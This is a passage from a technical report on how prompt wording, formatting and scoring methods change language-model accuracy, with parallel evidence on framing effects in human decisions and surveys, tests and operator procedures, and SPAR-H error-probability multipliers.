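| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaged words lowered every model's accuracy by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, a narrow range for models that differ so much in size and ability. Padding affected the models much less evenly. It lowered the smallest Llama model's accuracy by 21.6 points, which is the source of the study's headline figure of about 21%, but had little effect on the two commercial models.

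Paraphrasing the questions hardly changed accuracy, except for GPT-5. Models may have learned to handle rewording, but the paraphrases may also have been easier than the original questions. GPT-4o wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may replace unusual phrasing with something plainer. The result is therefore reassuring about clear rewordings by a machine, but it may not apply to those of a hurried person, which may be less helpful.

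Each figure is the worst result in its group. There were more kinds of word-level damage than of paraphrase, and that could by itself make the word-level losses larger. Another of their experiments suggests this doesn't explain the gap. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.79 points over three types of damage (typos, missing small words and extra spaces), about seven times what it lost under its worst paraphrase. Typos alone lowered its MMLU score by roughly 2 points.

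The contrast is weaker for GPT-5, at 9.3 points against 5.7. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning to save computing costs, and they describe its results as a lower bound on what it can do with altered prompts. Many testing programs use the same setting, but an operator's aid in a power plant presumably would not, so the GPT-5 results are of limited use for assessing such an aid.

#### How much the rankings move

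The study also found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open models and counts any change in ranking, including a swap between two neighbours. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt reordered the models considerably, lowering the rank correlation with the original order to 0.63–0.67. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left the correlation at 0.87–0.91, not far below the 0.94 that a single swap between neighbours produces.

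That difference is easy to miss from accuracy alone. Damage to words lowers every model's score by a similar amount, so their ranking changes little. Padding lowers some models' scores a lot and others' hardly at all. Padding therefore matters more to a buyer choosing between models, while both matter to an analyst estimating one model's error rate.

#### Several changes at once

Real prompts often contain more than one flaw. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to Qwen3 8B on MMLU and found drops of up to about 45 points, far more than either change caused alone. The order in which they applied the two changes also affected accuracy. On two larger models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added more typos, but extra spaces and line breaks did little further harm.

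This is a problem for any method that measures each flaw separately and then adds or multiplies the effects. The 45-point figure comes from the worst pair on a small model, Qwen3 8B, but only testing can show whether two small effects stay small together.

### A null result for paraphrases

Researchers are more likely to publish a paper about a 76-point gap than one about no gap, so small effects reported in papers on other subjects are valuable. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one. Models had to choose, for example, whether to deal first with a healthy dog standing in five centimetres of water or an e-book reader that had just fallen in. The study mainly measured how often a model chose the dog even though the e-book reader was in more danger.

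As a check on whether the results depended on phrasing, another model rewrote all 285 prompts. Two further models compared each rewrite with its original and rejected 23. Four models then answered the remaining 262, four times each. The table shows how much the rewording changed the share of answers that put the person or animal first.

| Model | Change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.0 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
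| GLM 5.3 Flash | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | −5.6 | −22.3 to +9.8 |

All four intervals include zero. For DeepSeek and Kimi, they also rule out a shift of more than about 6 points in either direction, so any effect on those models is probably small. The interval for Jev is too wide to exclude a large effect. The 262 prompts come from only 34 underlying scenes, so they provide less independent evidence than 262 unrelated prompts would.

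An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual answers, as the previous section showed with school science questions. Here, even with the original prompts, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi each chose consistently across four runs on only about 62–65% of prompts. Detecting modest effects of wording on particular choices would take a much larger sample or a steadier model.

### Does more reasoning help?

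Romanou and colleagues tested whether writing out its reasoning helps Claude Opus 4.5 cope with the three kinds of damaged words mentioned above. Reasoning raised accuracy overall but reduced the average loss from damage only from 2.79 points to 2.38, about a seventh. One would expect a larger reduction, because a model that reasons first has a chance to work out what a garbled question means before choosing an answer. The damage also made the written reasoning worse, according to GPT-5, which graded it. A model that misreads the question at the start may go on to reason carefully about the wrong question.

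That experiment concerns one model from 2025, and its baseline loss was already small. The scenes with the dog and the e-book reader offer indirect evidence from newer models, because Li and colleagues ran them at several reasoning settings. The figures here are the percentage of prompts on which the model never switched sides in four runs of the same wording:

| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
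|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 24.9 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.9 | 89.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 64.9 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.3 | 92.3 |

Reasoning made three of these models much steadier between runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already steady. The table can't show whether the models also became less sensitive to wording, because every run used the same wording. An experiment run at the lowest reasoning setting, as the paraphrase check was, can therefore exaggerate how erratic a model is in normal use. For some systems, increasing reasoning may improve consistency more than refining the prompt.

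### Single tries and consistent answers in late 2026

By November 2026, the best models could answer most easy questions correctly, but not every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, some with pictures. One shows a row of coffee mugs, and the model must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the versions in a family. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

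Much of the gap of about 11 points could come from random errors rather than wording. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴), even if the wording never changes. The versions in a family also differ in more than wording. Faisal explains that some change the objects or the layout of the scene, and new objects can change the correct answer. By the definition used here, those versions are related questions, not prompt variants.

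The choice of questions lowers the scores further, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Misperceived pictures caused 73% of the remaining errors, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. A system that processes only written alarm messages would not face that problem.

The exam is a good measure of how misleading a best-case score can be. In a comparison of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each model solved at least 98.5% of the families when one success in four was enough. When every answer had to be right, scores ranged from 92.4% down to 18.6%. The best-case score is a poor guide for an operator, who has to open the correct valve on the first try.

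## How much comes from the scoring and how much from the model

To count right answers, a tester needs a procedure for determining which answer the model gave. If that procedure fails when the layout changes, the results look just like prompt sensitivity, even if the model answered correctly every time.

### How scoring can lose a right answer

In likelihood scoring, the software computes how probable each listed answer is as the next piece of text and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The model doesn't write an answer. For multiple-choice questions, the software often compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D.

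Suppose the glucose prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.25. The software records A, which is correct. The tester then switches to a template that asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". The next token is now almost certain to be "I", so the four letters get very little probability, perhaps 0.001 for A and 0.002 for B. The software records B, although the model would have written "I have chosen option A".

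In rule-based extraction, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for the answer. A rule that looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter works as long as the model uses that form. If a new template ends with "Your response:", the model may reply "Through GLUT4, the first option". Even if that option is correct, the program finds no letter and marks the reply wrong. Cruder rules can also err in the model's favour. If the correct answer is A, a rule that takes the first capital letter standing alone would mark any reply beginning "A muscle cell" as correct, whichever option the model chose.

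### The argument that sensitivity is mostly an artifact

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that failures like these account for much of the sensitivity found in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and the models always picked the most probable next token. They scored the replies with an LLM judge (a large language model that assesses other models' output) and, where they could, also with the older procedures. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

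The most striking result concerns Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points around a mean of 90%. Random guessing gets 25% on four options, so the worst templates probably broke the scoring rather than the model. (The paper puts the range under the judge at 17 points. That must be a slip, because 12 accuracies that far apart have a standard deviation of at least 3 points.)

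Model rankings became steadier as well. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, four open models | LLM judge, same four models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A fair comparison of the two columns uses the same four open models. Adding the three commercial models raises the correlation, partly because they score above all the open models with every template, at least on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA, the ranking of the four open models still depends heavily on the template.

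A good scoring rule can work as well as a judge. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either the program or the judge. The artifact also affects older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8, so scoring probably inflated some of the large spreads in older studies. This result doesn't show how much of the 76-point gap in Sclar and colleagues' study was an artifact, because they used different models and changed different parts of the prompt.

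Whether a risk analyst should discount these failures depends on who or what receives the model's output. A crew member who reads "use the backup line" will understand it in any format. But if a program must extract the valve number by a fixed rule, a correct reply in the wrong format is a real failure, and the older scoring may be more accurate.

### Items that flip behind a steady average

Hua and colleagues also had three students check the replies. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table shows how often the verdict, right or wrong, was the same every time.

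| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |

The paper concludes that templates have "minimal impact on the answer correctness". This is hard to reconcile with its GPQA figure, which means that 48% of the questions flipped. Rigid scoring can't explain those flips, because people marked the answers and seldom disagreed with each other. Random token choice can't explain them either, because the software always picked the most probable token.

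The 48% does need some context. With only 50 questions, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 34% and 62%. Twelve templates also give each question many chances to flip. A comparison of two templates is closer to what happens when a developer edits a prompt once, and the paper's agreement statistic puts a limit on it. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for chance level to 1 for perfect agreement. If *p* is the model's accuracy, the share of items on which two randomly chosen templates disagree is

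(1 − kappa) × 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The second factor is never more than one half, and kappa was 0.67 on GPQA, so two templates disagree on at most about 16% of the questions. That is much less alarming than 48%, but still a lot for a change of template that should make no difference.

The figures for two other benchmarks probably overstate the effect of wording. The MATH templates contained different solved examples, so they are not prompt variants as defined here. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the students disagreed with each other more often, and some of the apparent flips may be marking errors.

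Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge shows how both sets of results can be true. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which implies a spread of roughly 1.6 points over 12 templates, yet 14% of the sampled questions flipped, which is another item-by-prompt interaction.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measures the strength of such interactions:

interaction fraction = 1 − (spread between template averages ÷ average spread within an item)

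The spread within an item is its score under its best template minus its score under its worst. If the same template is best for every item and another is worst for every item, the average spread within items equals the spread between template averages, and the fraction is 0. If the best and worst templates differ from item to item, the template averages barely differ and the fraction approaches 1. The ARC-Challenge figures give about 1 − 1.6/14, or 0.89.

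Sadrieh measured this fraction in four models on 11 datasets and found an average of 54%. On average, then, comparing the mean scores of the best and worst templates misses more than half of the variation. The fraction was above 70% on two language-understanding datasets, ANLI and WiC, but only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly everything. It was lower in the larger models, falling from 66% in the smaller Qwen3 model to 41% in the larger one.

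Likelihood scoring can also hide sensitivity to wording. As Sadrieh points out, it only requires the correct option to remain slightly more likely than the others on a fixed list. A deployed model usually has no such list, and its written replies may change much more when the prompt is reworded.

### ParaEval: the wording of the answers

Some tests score each answer by how likely the model finds its full text, instead of its letter. On these tests, a model that often saw the benchmark's wording in training has an advantage over one that learned the same fact in other words.

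*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* tests this by training one model on a collection of English text and another on the same text after machine translation into Spanish and back, which changed the phrasing but kept the facts nearly the same. Under standard scoring, the first model scored 2.3 points higher on the easier ARC questions and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag.

The study's remedy, ParaEval, has a language model write about five paraphrases of every option, right and wrong. It scores each option by the likelihood of its most likely version, then compares the options. With this method, the gap on ARC shrank to 0.1 points, and the second model moved ahead by 1.3 points on HellaSwag. These results are good evidence that the original gaps came mostly from phrasing.

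The study also found that paraphrasing only the correct answer, and keeping its most likely version, raised the smallest model's accuracy on the easier ARC questions by about 8 points. This result needs more caution, because some gain was inevitable when the correct answer had several chances at a high score and each wrong answer had only one. ParaEval avoids this problem by treating all options alike.

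ParaEval shows whether a model has learned a fact in at least one wording, which is useful for comparing training methods. Like any best-case score, it is less useful for estimating an error probability. It also varies only the answers, not the question.

### Does an LLM judge bring its own sensitivity?

A judge is a language model with a prompt, so rewording its instructions may change its verdicts. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the easy task of comparing a reply with a known answer. It agreed almost perfectly with the students on four benchmarks (kappa of at least 0.97), but less well on NarrativeQA (0.67). Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave similar results. However, Hua and colleagues didn't report rewording the judging instructions.

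In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of rewording from random variation in 25 judges, and they present their work partly as a reply to Hua and colleagues. Each judge assessed an item twice under one instruction and then twice under a reworded one. They measured the effect of rewording as the judge's agreement across the two wordings minus its agreement with itself on identical prompts.

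| Task | What the judge decides | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is accurate | −5.7 |
| Preference | Which of two replies is better | −4.5 |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | −3.4 |

After Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only coherence and factuality showed losses from rewording clearly above the 2 points they treat as meaningful. Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When they reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. Losses also varied widely between judges. On factuality, the loss was 1.6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 11.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

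They acknowledge a weakness in the subtraction. A judge that often contradicts itself on identical prompts has little agreement left to lose, so it can look insensitive to wording. They therefore disregarded results where a judge's agreement with itself was below 90%. No one independently checked that the paired instructions meant the same thing, so some of the lost agreement may reflect small differences in meaning.

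Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report much larger effects. They gave five judge models the original instructions and four paraphrases for each kind of assessment. With the instructions unchanged, repeated runs agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the paraphrases, the average kappa was 0.40 in their results table but 0.24 in the text.

In one of their tasks, the judge compares an answer with the correct one, much as in Hua and colleagues' study. Kappa on this task averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.20 to 0.85 depending on the judge, so having the correct answer may not be enough to make a judge reliable. However, the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for disagreement than deciding only whether two answers match.

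The wording of the judge prompt could also change how models ranked. When judges rated four models' answers to questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test, the models' rank positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between judge prompts. In one test of dialogue, they never changed. The rankings used samples of 100 items, so a few changed verdicts could make closely matched models swap places.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that task. Yagubyan calls the trials identical, but the order of the answers varied at random, so some of the disagreement may come from order. A second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases (25%). The answers were closely matched, so that figure is a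 poor guide to how models judge clear-cut cases. With only 20 trials per prompt, a near-even split can also produce a different majority by chance.

The judge probably adds little sensitivity when it only matches a reply to a short known answer and people have checked its verdicts. But when it rates quality on a scale, the wording of its own prompt can have a larger effect than the one a tester set out to measure.

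### What happens inside the model

Scoring doesn't explain the flips that people confirmed by hand, so some of the sensitivity must arise in the model. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates it in a series of steps called layers. The last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities for the next token. If two prompts with the same meaning produced the same hidden state there, they would get the same answer. Most of what follows comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it may not apply to the largest current ones.

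#### Similar words, similar states

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, trained small models to act in text-based games, rewarding them for reaching a goal. They wrote four prompt formats with the same information. In a game about household tasks, two of the models trained on one format succeeded more than 90% of the time with that format, but success dropped sharply with other formats.

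They then measured how similar the hidden states were for different situations in the same format, and for the same situation in different formats. They found a strong bias towards the format. If the states mainly reflected meaning, the same situation would have produced similar states in every format. Sadrieh describes the pattern as grouping prompts by shared words rather than by meaning.

Similarity alone can't show that this grouping causes errors. Aissi and colleagues added a training term that pulls together the states for the same situation, and the models then performed better on new formats. This supports a causal link, at least in small models that had learned a game from one format.

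#### Why small differences can grow

Liu and Chu approach the question mathematically. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let Δ*h* be the difference between them. The gradient *g* describes how quickly the log probability of the correct token changes as the hidden state changes. For small differences, the change in log probability is approximately *g* · Δ*h*, which gives a limit:

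|change in log probability| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖ (approximately)

The double bars denote the length of a vector. The limit is small if the two states are close together or if the output hardly depends on the state. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the states grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to stop the limit from rising.

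Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they scaled only the image model's vectors to length 1. That scaling limits distances to 2, and they report a distance of 70 for the language model. Hidden states tend to get longer in later layers, which may explain some of the growth in distance.

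A high limit also allows a large change in the answer without guaranteeing one. To test for a cause, Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This confirms that the difference passes through the hidden states, as it almost has to, but doesn't explain why training leaves the two states different.

They also compared different edits in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model. Typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by spacing and punctuation errors and then by paraphrases. Typos break familiar words into unusual tokens, which may help explain why damaged words reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did in Brittlebench.

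They also found that the template usually had more influence than the question on the model's raw score for the next token. This influence doesn't necessarily change the answer, because a template that raises the raw scores of all tokens equally leaves their probabilities unchanged.

#### Training updates that conflict

One remedy is to train the model on several phrasings of each task. Each phrasing produces its own update, a proposed change to every parameter, and ordinary training averages these updates. Sadrieh found that in Llama-3.2-1B, the updates from at least two phrasings went in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the updates' size.

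The 57% figure makes the conflict look somewhat larger than it is. If five phrasings produced unrelated updates, at least two of the updates would disagree on about 94% of the parameters by chance. The actual updates were fairly similar overall, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The model learns mostly the same thing from each phrasing, though the phrasings interfere with each other a good deal.

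Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, is meant to reduce that interference. It discards the smallest fifth of the proposed changes from each phrasing. Then, for each parameter, it averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total. If three phrasings produce proposed changes of +3, +2 and −2 to a parameter, ordinary averaging gives +1, while Prompt-TIES gives +2.5.

On the two smallest models, this roughly halved the variation in an item's score between phrasings, counting only items the model could solve under at least one phrasing. On the two 8-billion-parameter models the advantage disappeared, even though updates conflicted about as much in the one Sadrieh checked. Those models were trained by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, so the difference may come from the training method rather than from size. The experiment shows that conflicting updates contribute to sensitivity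 in some small models, but not that they are its main cause in general.

A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Sadrieh examined six questions on which one model's answers were especially unstable after ordinary training. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to four of them under every phrasing, but one of those four answers was wrong.

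## How wording changes people's answers and operators' errors

Psychologists' best-known experiments on wording concern choices and opinions, which have no correct answer, so the results are not error rates. The smaller body of work on tests, instructions and operating procedures is more useful to a risk analyst, because it covers tasks that people can get right or wrong.

### Framing and preferences

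In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked students to choose between two programmes against it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

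The outcomes are the same in both versions, but 72% of the 152 students in the first group chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of the 155 in the second. A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same outcomes differently. Each student saw only one version, but a 50-point gap between two random groups means that at least roughly half the students would have chosen differently under the other version.

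Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. In a 1992 paper they estimated that the felt value of a gain or loss of size *x* grows roughly as *x*^0.88. Leaving out their adjustment for how people perceive probabilities, the disease problem then works out as follows:

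| Version | Certain programme | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 | Certain programme |
| Deaths | 400^0.88 ≈ 195 | ⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ 186 | Gamble |

Higher numbers are better in the first row and worse in the second. The wording sets the reference point, and the curve then determines how people answer.

The effect replicates but is smaller. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the first report of the Many Labs project. They found an effect size of about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. If the two groups' choices are symmetric around 50%, an effect of 0.6 means that about 63% choose the certain programme in one version and 37% in the other, a gap of about 27 points.

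Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reported a similar figure in *A Meta-Analytic Re-Appraisal of the Framing Effect*. They reanalysed the experiments from a 1998 meta-analysis, correcting for journals' preference for significant results, and estimated an effect of 0.52. For experiments published in 2016, they found 0.56. The effect size varied with the details of the task, so no single number describes framing in general.

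Researchers dispute whether the two versions mean the same thing. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain programme more attractive. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) tried similar clarifications in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* and still found the effect. Misreading may explain some of the original gap, but probably not all of it.

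Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of wording. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, gave doctors, patients and business students figures for two lung cancer treatments. Surgery kills some patients at once but leaves more alive after five years than radiation does. Only 18% of participants preferred radiation when the figures showed how many patients survive, compared with 44% when they showed how many die. The wording affected doctors as much as the others.

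Someone who would choose surgery under one description and radiation under the other is inconsistent, but nobody can say which choice is the error. The 26-point shift is a change in preference, so entering it in a fault tree as a human error probability would be a mistake.

### Survey questions

Opinions change with wording as well. Rugg (1941), in *Experiments in Wording Questions*, reported a poll that asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy and others whether it should forbid them. Among those with an opinion, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them.

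Schuman and Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s and describe it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Far fewer people wanted to stop such speeches by then, but the two verbs still produced gaps of roughly 15 to 25 points. Klein and colleagues also repeated Rugg's question and reported a larger effect than the original.

Holleman (1999) compared how answers to "forbid" questions and "allow" questions relate to other answers from the same people. The results suggest that both questions measure the same underlying attitude, but that a person needs a stronger attitude to say "yes, forbid" than to say "no, don't allow". If so, the wording changes people's answers without changing their opinions, even though "forbid" sounds harsher and might seem to describe a different policy.

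The order of the answer options also changes people's answers. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) used a national survey in which people saw a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and chose the three most important. Some people got the list in reverse order. People chose qualities more often when they were near the top of the card, and this effect was larger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies.

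Krosnick and Alwin argue that many people stop at the first options that seem good enough instead of weighing all 13. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, people often favor the last ones instead, because they remember those best. The direction of the bias therefore depends on both the order of the options and how they are presented.

### Tests with a correct answer

Multiple-choice tests have correct answers, so they can show whether layout causes errors. In *Guess Where*, Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003) found that people who don't know an answer tend to choose a middle option. When asked an isolated question, they preferred middle positions to outer ones by as much as three or four to one. Question writers also tend to put the correct answer in the middle.

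Both habits are weaker on real tests, because testing companies balance the positions of the correct answers and test-takers spread their guesses over a long series of questions. Still, on a typical four-option test, about 55% of wrong answers are in the two middle positions, compared with the 50% expected from an even spread. Questions with the correct answer in the middle are therefore slightly easier.

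By a rough calculation, this effect is small. If guesses follow the same 55:45 split, a guesser picks each middle position 27.5% of the time and each outer one 22.5%. If one test-taker in five is guessing, moving the correct answer from the edge to the middle raises the share of correct answers by one percentage point (0.2 × 5). The effect would be larger on a question that almost everyone guesses.

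The effect on individual questions may be less regular. *The Effect of Altering the Position of Options in a Multiple-Choice Examination* (Cizek, 1994) reports an experiment that reordered the options of some questions in a medical certification examination. As in an item-by-prompt interaction in language models, some questions became easier and others harder, with no pattern that would have let Cizek predict which.

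#### A format that changes the calculation

Much larger effects on correctness appear when a rewording makes the problem easier to work out. Consider a screening test for a disease that 1% of women have. The test detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm in 9.6% of healthy women. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have the disease? The answer requires Bayes' rule:

(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

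The same facts can be stated as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have the disease and 8 of those test positive, while 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have the disease, which is again about 7.8%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave students 15 Bayesian reasoning problems. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used percentages and in 46% when they used counts. In a meta-analysis of later studies, McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found a rise from about 4% with percentages to 24% with counts. Counts make a large difference, though most people still get the answer wrong.

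The two versions are variants under the definition used for prompts, but in the second, part of the arithmetic is already done. A gain of 20 or 30 points from such a change is weak evidence of what would happen if someone only moved a heading or replaced a word with a synonym.

### Plainer instructions

Experiments on the language of instructions and questions more closely resemble the situation of an operator following a written procedure. They mostly find that simpler wording helps, and helps some readers much more than others.

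Jones (1966) tested negation in *The Effect of a Negative Qualifier in an Instruction* by asking people to mark certain digits on a printed sheet. One instruction listed the digits to mark. Another, which required the same marks, listed the digits to leave alone and told people to mark the rest. People worked more slowly and made more mistakes with the negative instruction.

In *The Language Factor in Mathematics Tests*, Abedi and Lord (2001) simplified the English of mathematics questions without changing the mathematics. They replaced unfamiliar words, turned passive verbs into active ones and broke up long phrases. The 1,174 pupils, aged about 13 or 14, scored slightly better on the simplified questions. Pupils in low and average mathematics classes benefited most, as did those still learning English.

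Simplified English is a restricted vocabulary and set of grammar rules that the aerospace industry uses for its manuals. In *Field Evaluation of Simplified English for Aircraft Workcards*, Chervak, Drury and Ouellette (1996) gave licensed aircraft maintenance technicians job instructions written with or without these rules, then asked them questions about the content. Technicians understood the simplified versions better, especially when the job was complicated or English was not their first language.

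These last two experiments measured answers on paper. A technician who misreads a card may still notice the mistake on reaching the aircraft, so an increase in reading errors need not produce an equal increase in maintenance errors. The benefit also varies with the reader, which is a problem for a method that assigns a fixed penalty to bad wording.

### How SPAR-H rates a written procedure

Nuclear regulators have long treated wording as a safety matter. As part of its response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC set out in *Task I.C* to improve the content, wording and format of plant procedures, the written sequences of steps that operators follow, for example, after an alarm.

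SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), the multiplier method mentioned earlier, turns the quality of such a procedure into a number. Its standard error rate, the nominal HEP, is 0.01 for diagnosis, which covers all the thinking, and 0.001 for action, such as turning a switch. With its eight performance-shaping factors, the formula is:

HEP = nominal HEP × multiplier₁ × multiplier₂ × … × multiplier₈

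One of the eight performance shaping factors is procedures. The definitions below follow *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2012). The multipliers come from the method's 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883, as given in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007).

| Level | Meaning | Multiplier | Diagnosis HEP | Action HEP |
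|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not available | The task needs a procedure and there is none | 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Incomplete | Needed information or steps are missing | 20 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Available but poor | Bad formatting, ambiguity, inconsistency or inaccurate content | 5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Nominal | Adequate, or not important to the outcome | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Diagnostic or symptom-oriented | Helps operators find the cause, or keeps the plant safe without finding it | 0.5 | 0.005 | – |

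The fifth level applies only to diagnosis. Whaley and colleagues write that it lowers the error probability "by a factor of 10", but its multiplier is 0.5, which only halves the probability. The factor of 10 is probably a slip, so the figure to use is 0.5. They may have confused it with the multiplier of 0.1 that SPAR-H gives to an obvious diagnosis under another factor, complexity.

Suppose an operator has to open a valve using an ambiguous procedure, and every other factor is nominal. The action HEP is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, or one failure in 200 attempts.

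Most tasks also require some thought, so Whaley and colleagues advise including diagnosis unless there is a strong reason not to. If the ambiguity also affects diagnosis, the diagnosis HEP is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, and the total HEP is about 0.055. With a good procedure, the total would be 0.011. In the earlier cooling-pipe example, the ambiguous procedure raises the accident frequency from 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

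Multiplication can produce impossible results. If there is no procedure (50) and the operator is under extreme stress (5), the diagnosis HEP comes to 0.01 × 250 = 2.5. SPAR-H then uses a corrected formula, in which *N* is the nominal HEP and *C* the product of the multipliers:

HEP = *N* × *C* ÷ [*N* × (*C* − 1) + 1]

In this case it gives 2.5 ÷ 3.49, or about 0.72.

#### What the levels combine

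"Available but poor" is the level closest to prompt wording because its definition includes formatting and ambiguity. But it also covers procedures that contain wrong information or direct the operator to do the wrong thing. An operator who follows such a procedure perfectly will still fail. A language model that follows a wrong instruction in its prompt would also fail, but this would not be called sensitivity to wording.

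The ranking is also odd. A procedure with a missing step gets a multiplier of 20, while one with a wrong step gets only 5, although a wrong step could easily be more dangerous.

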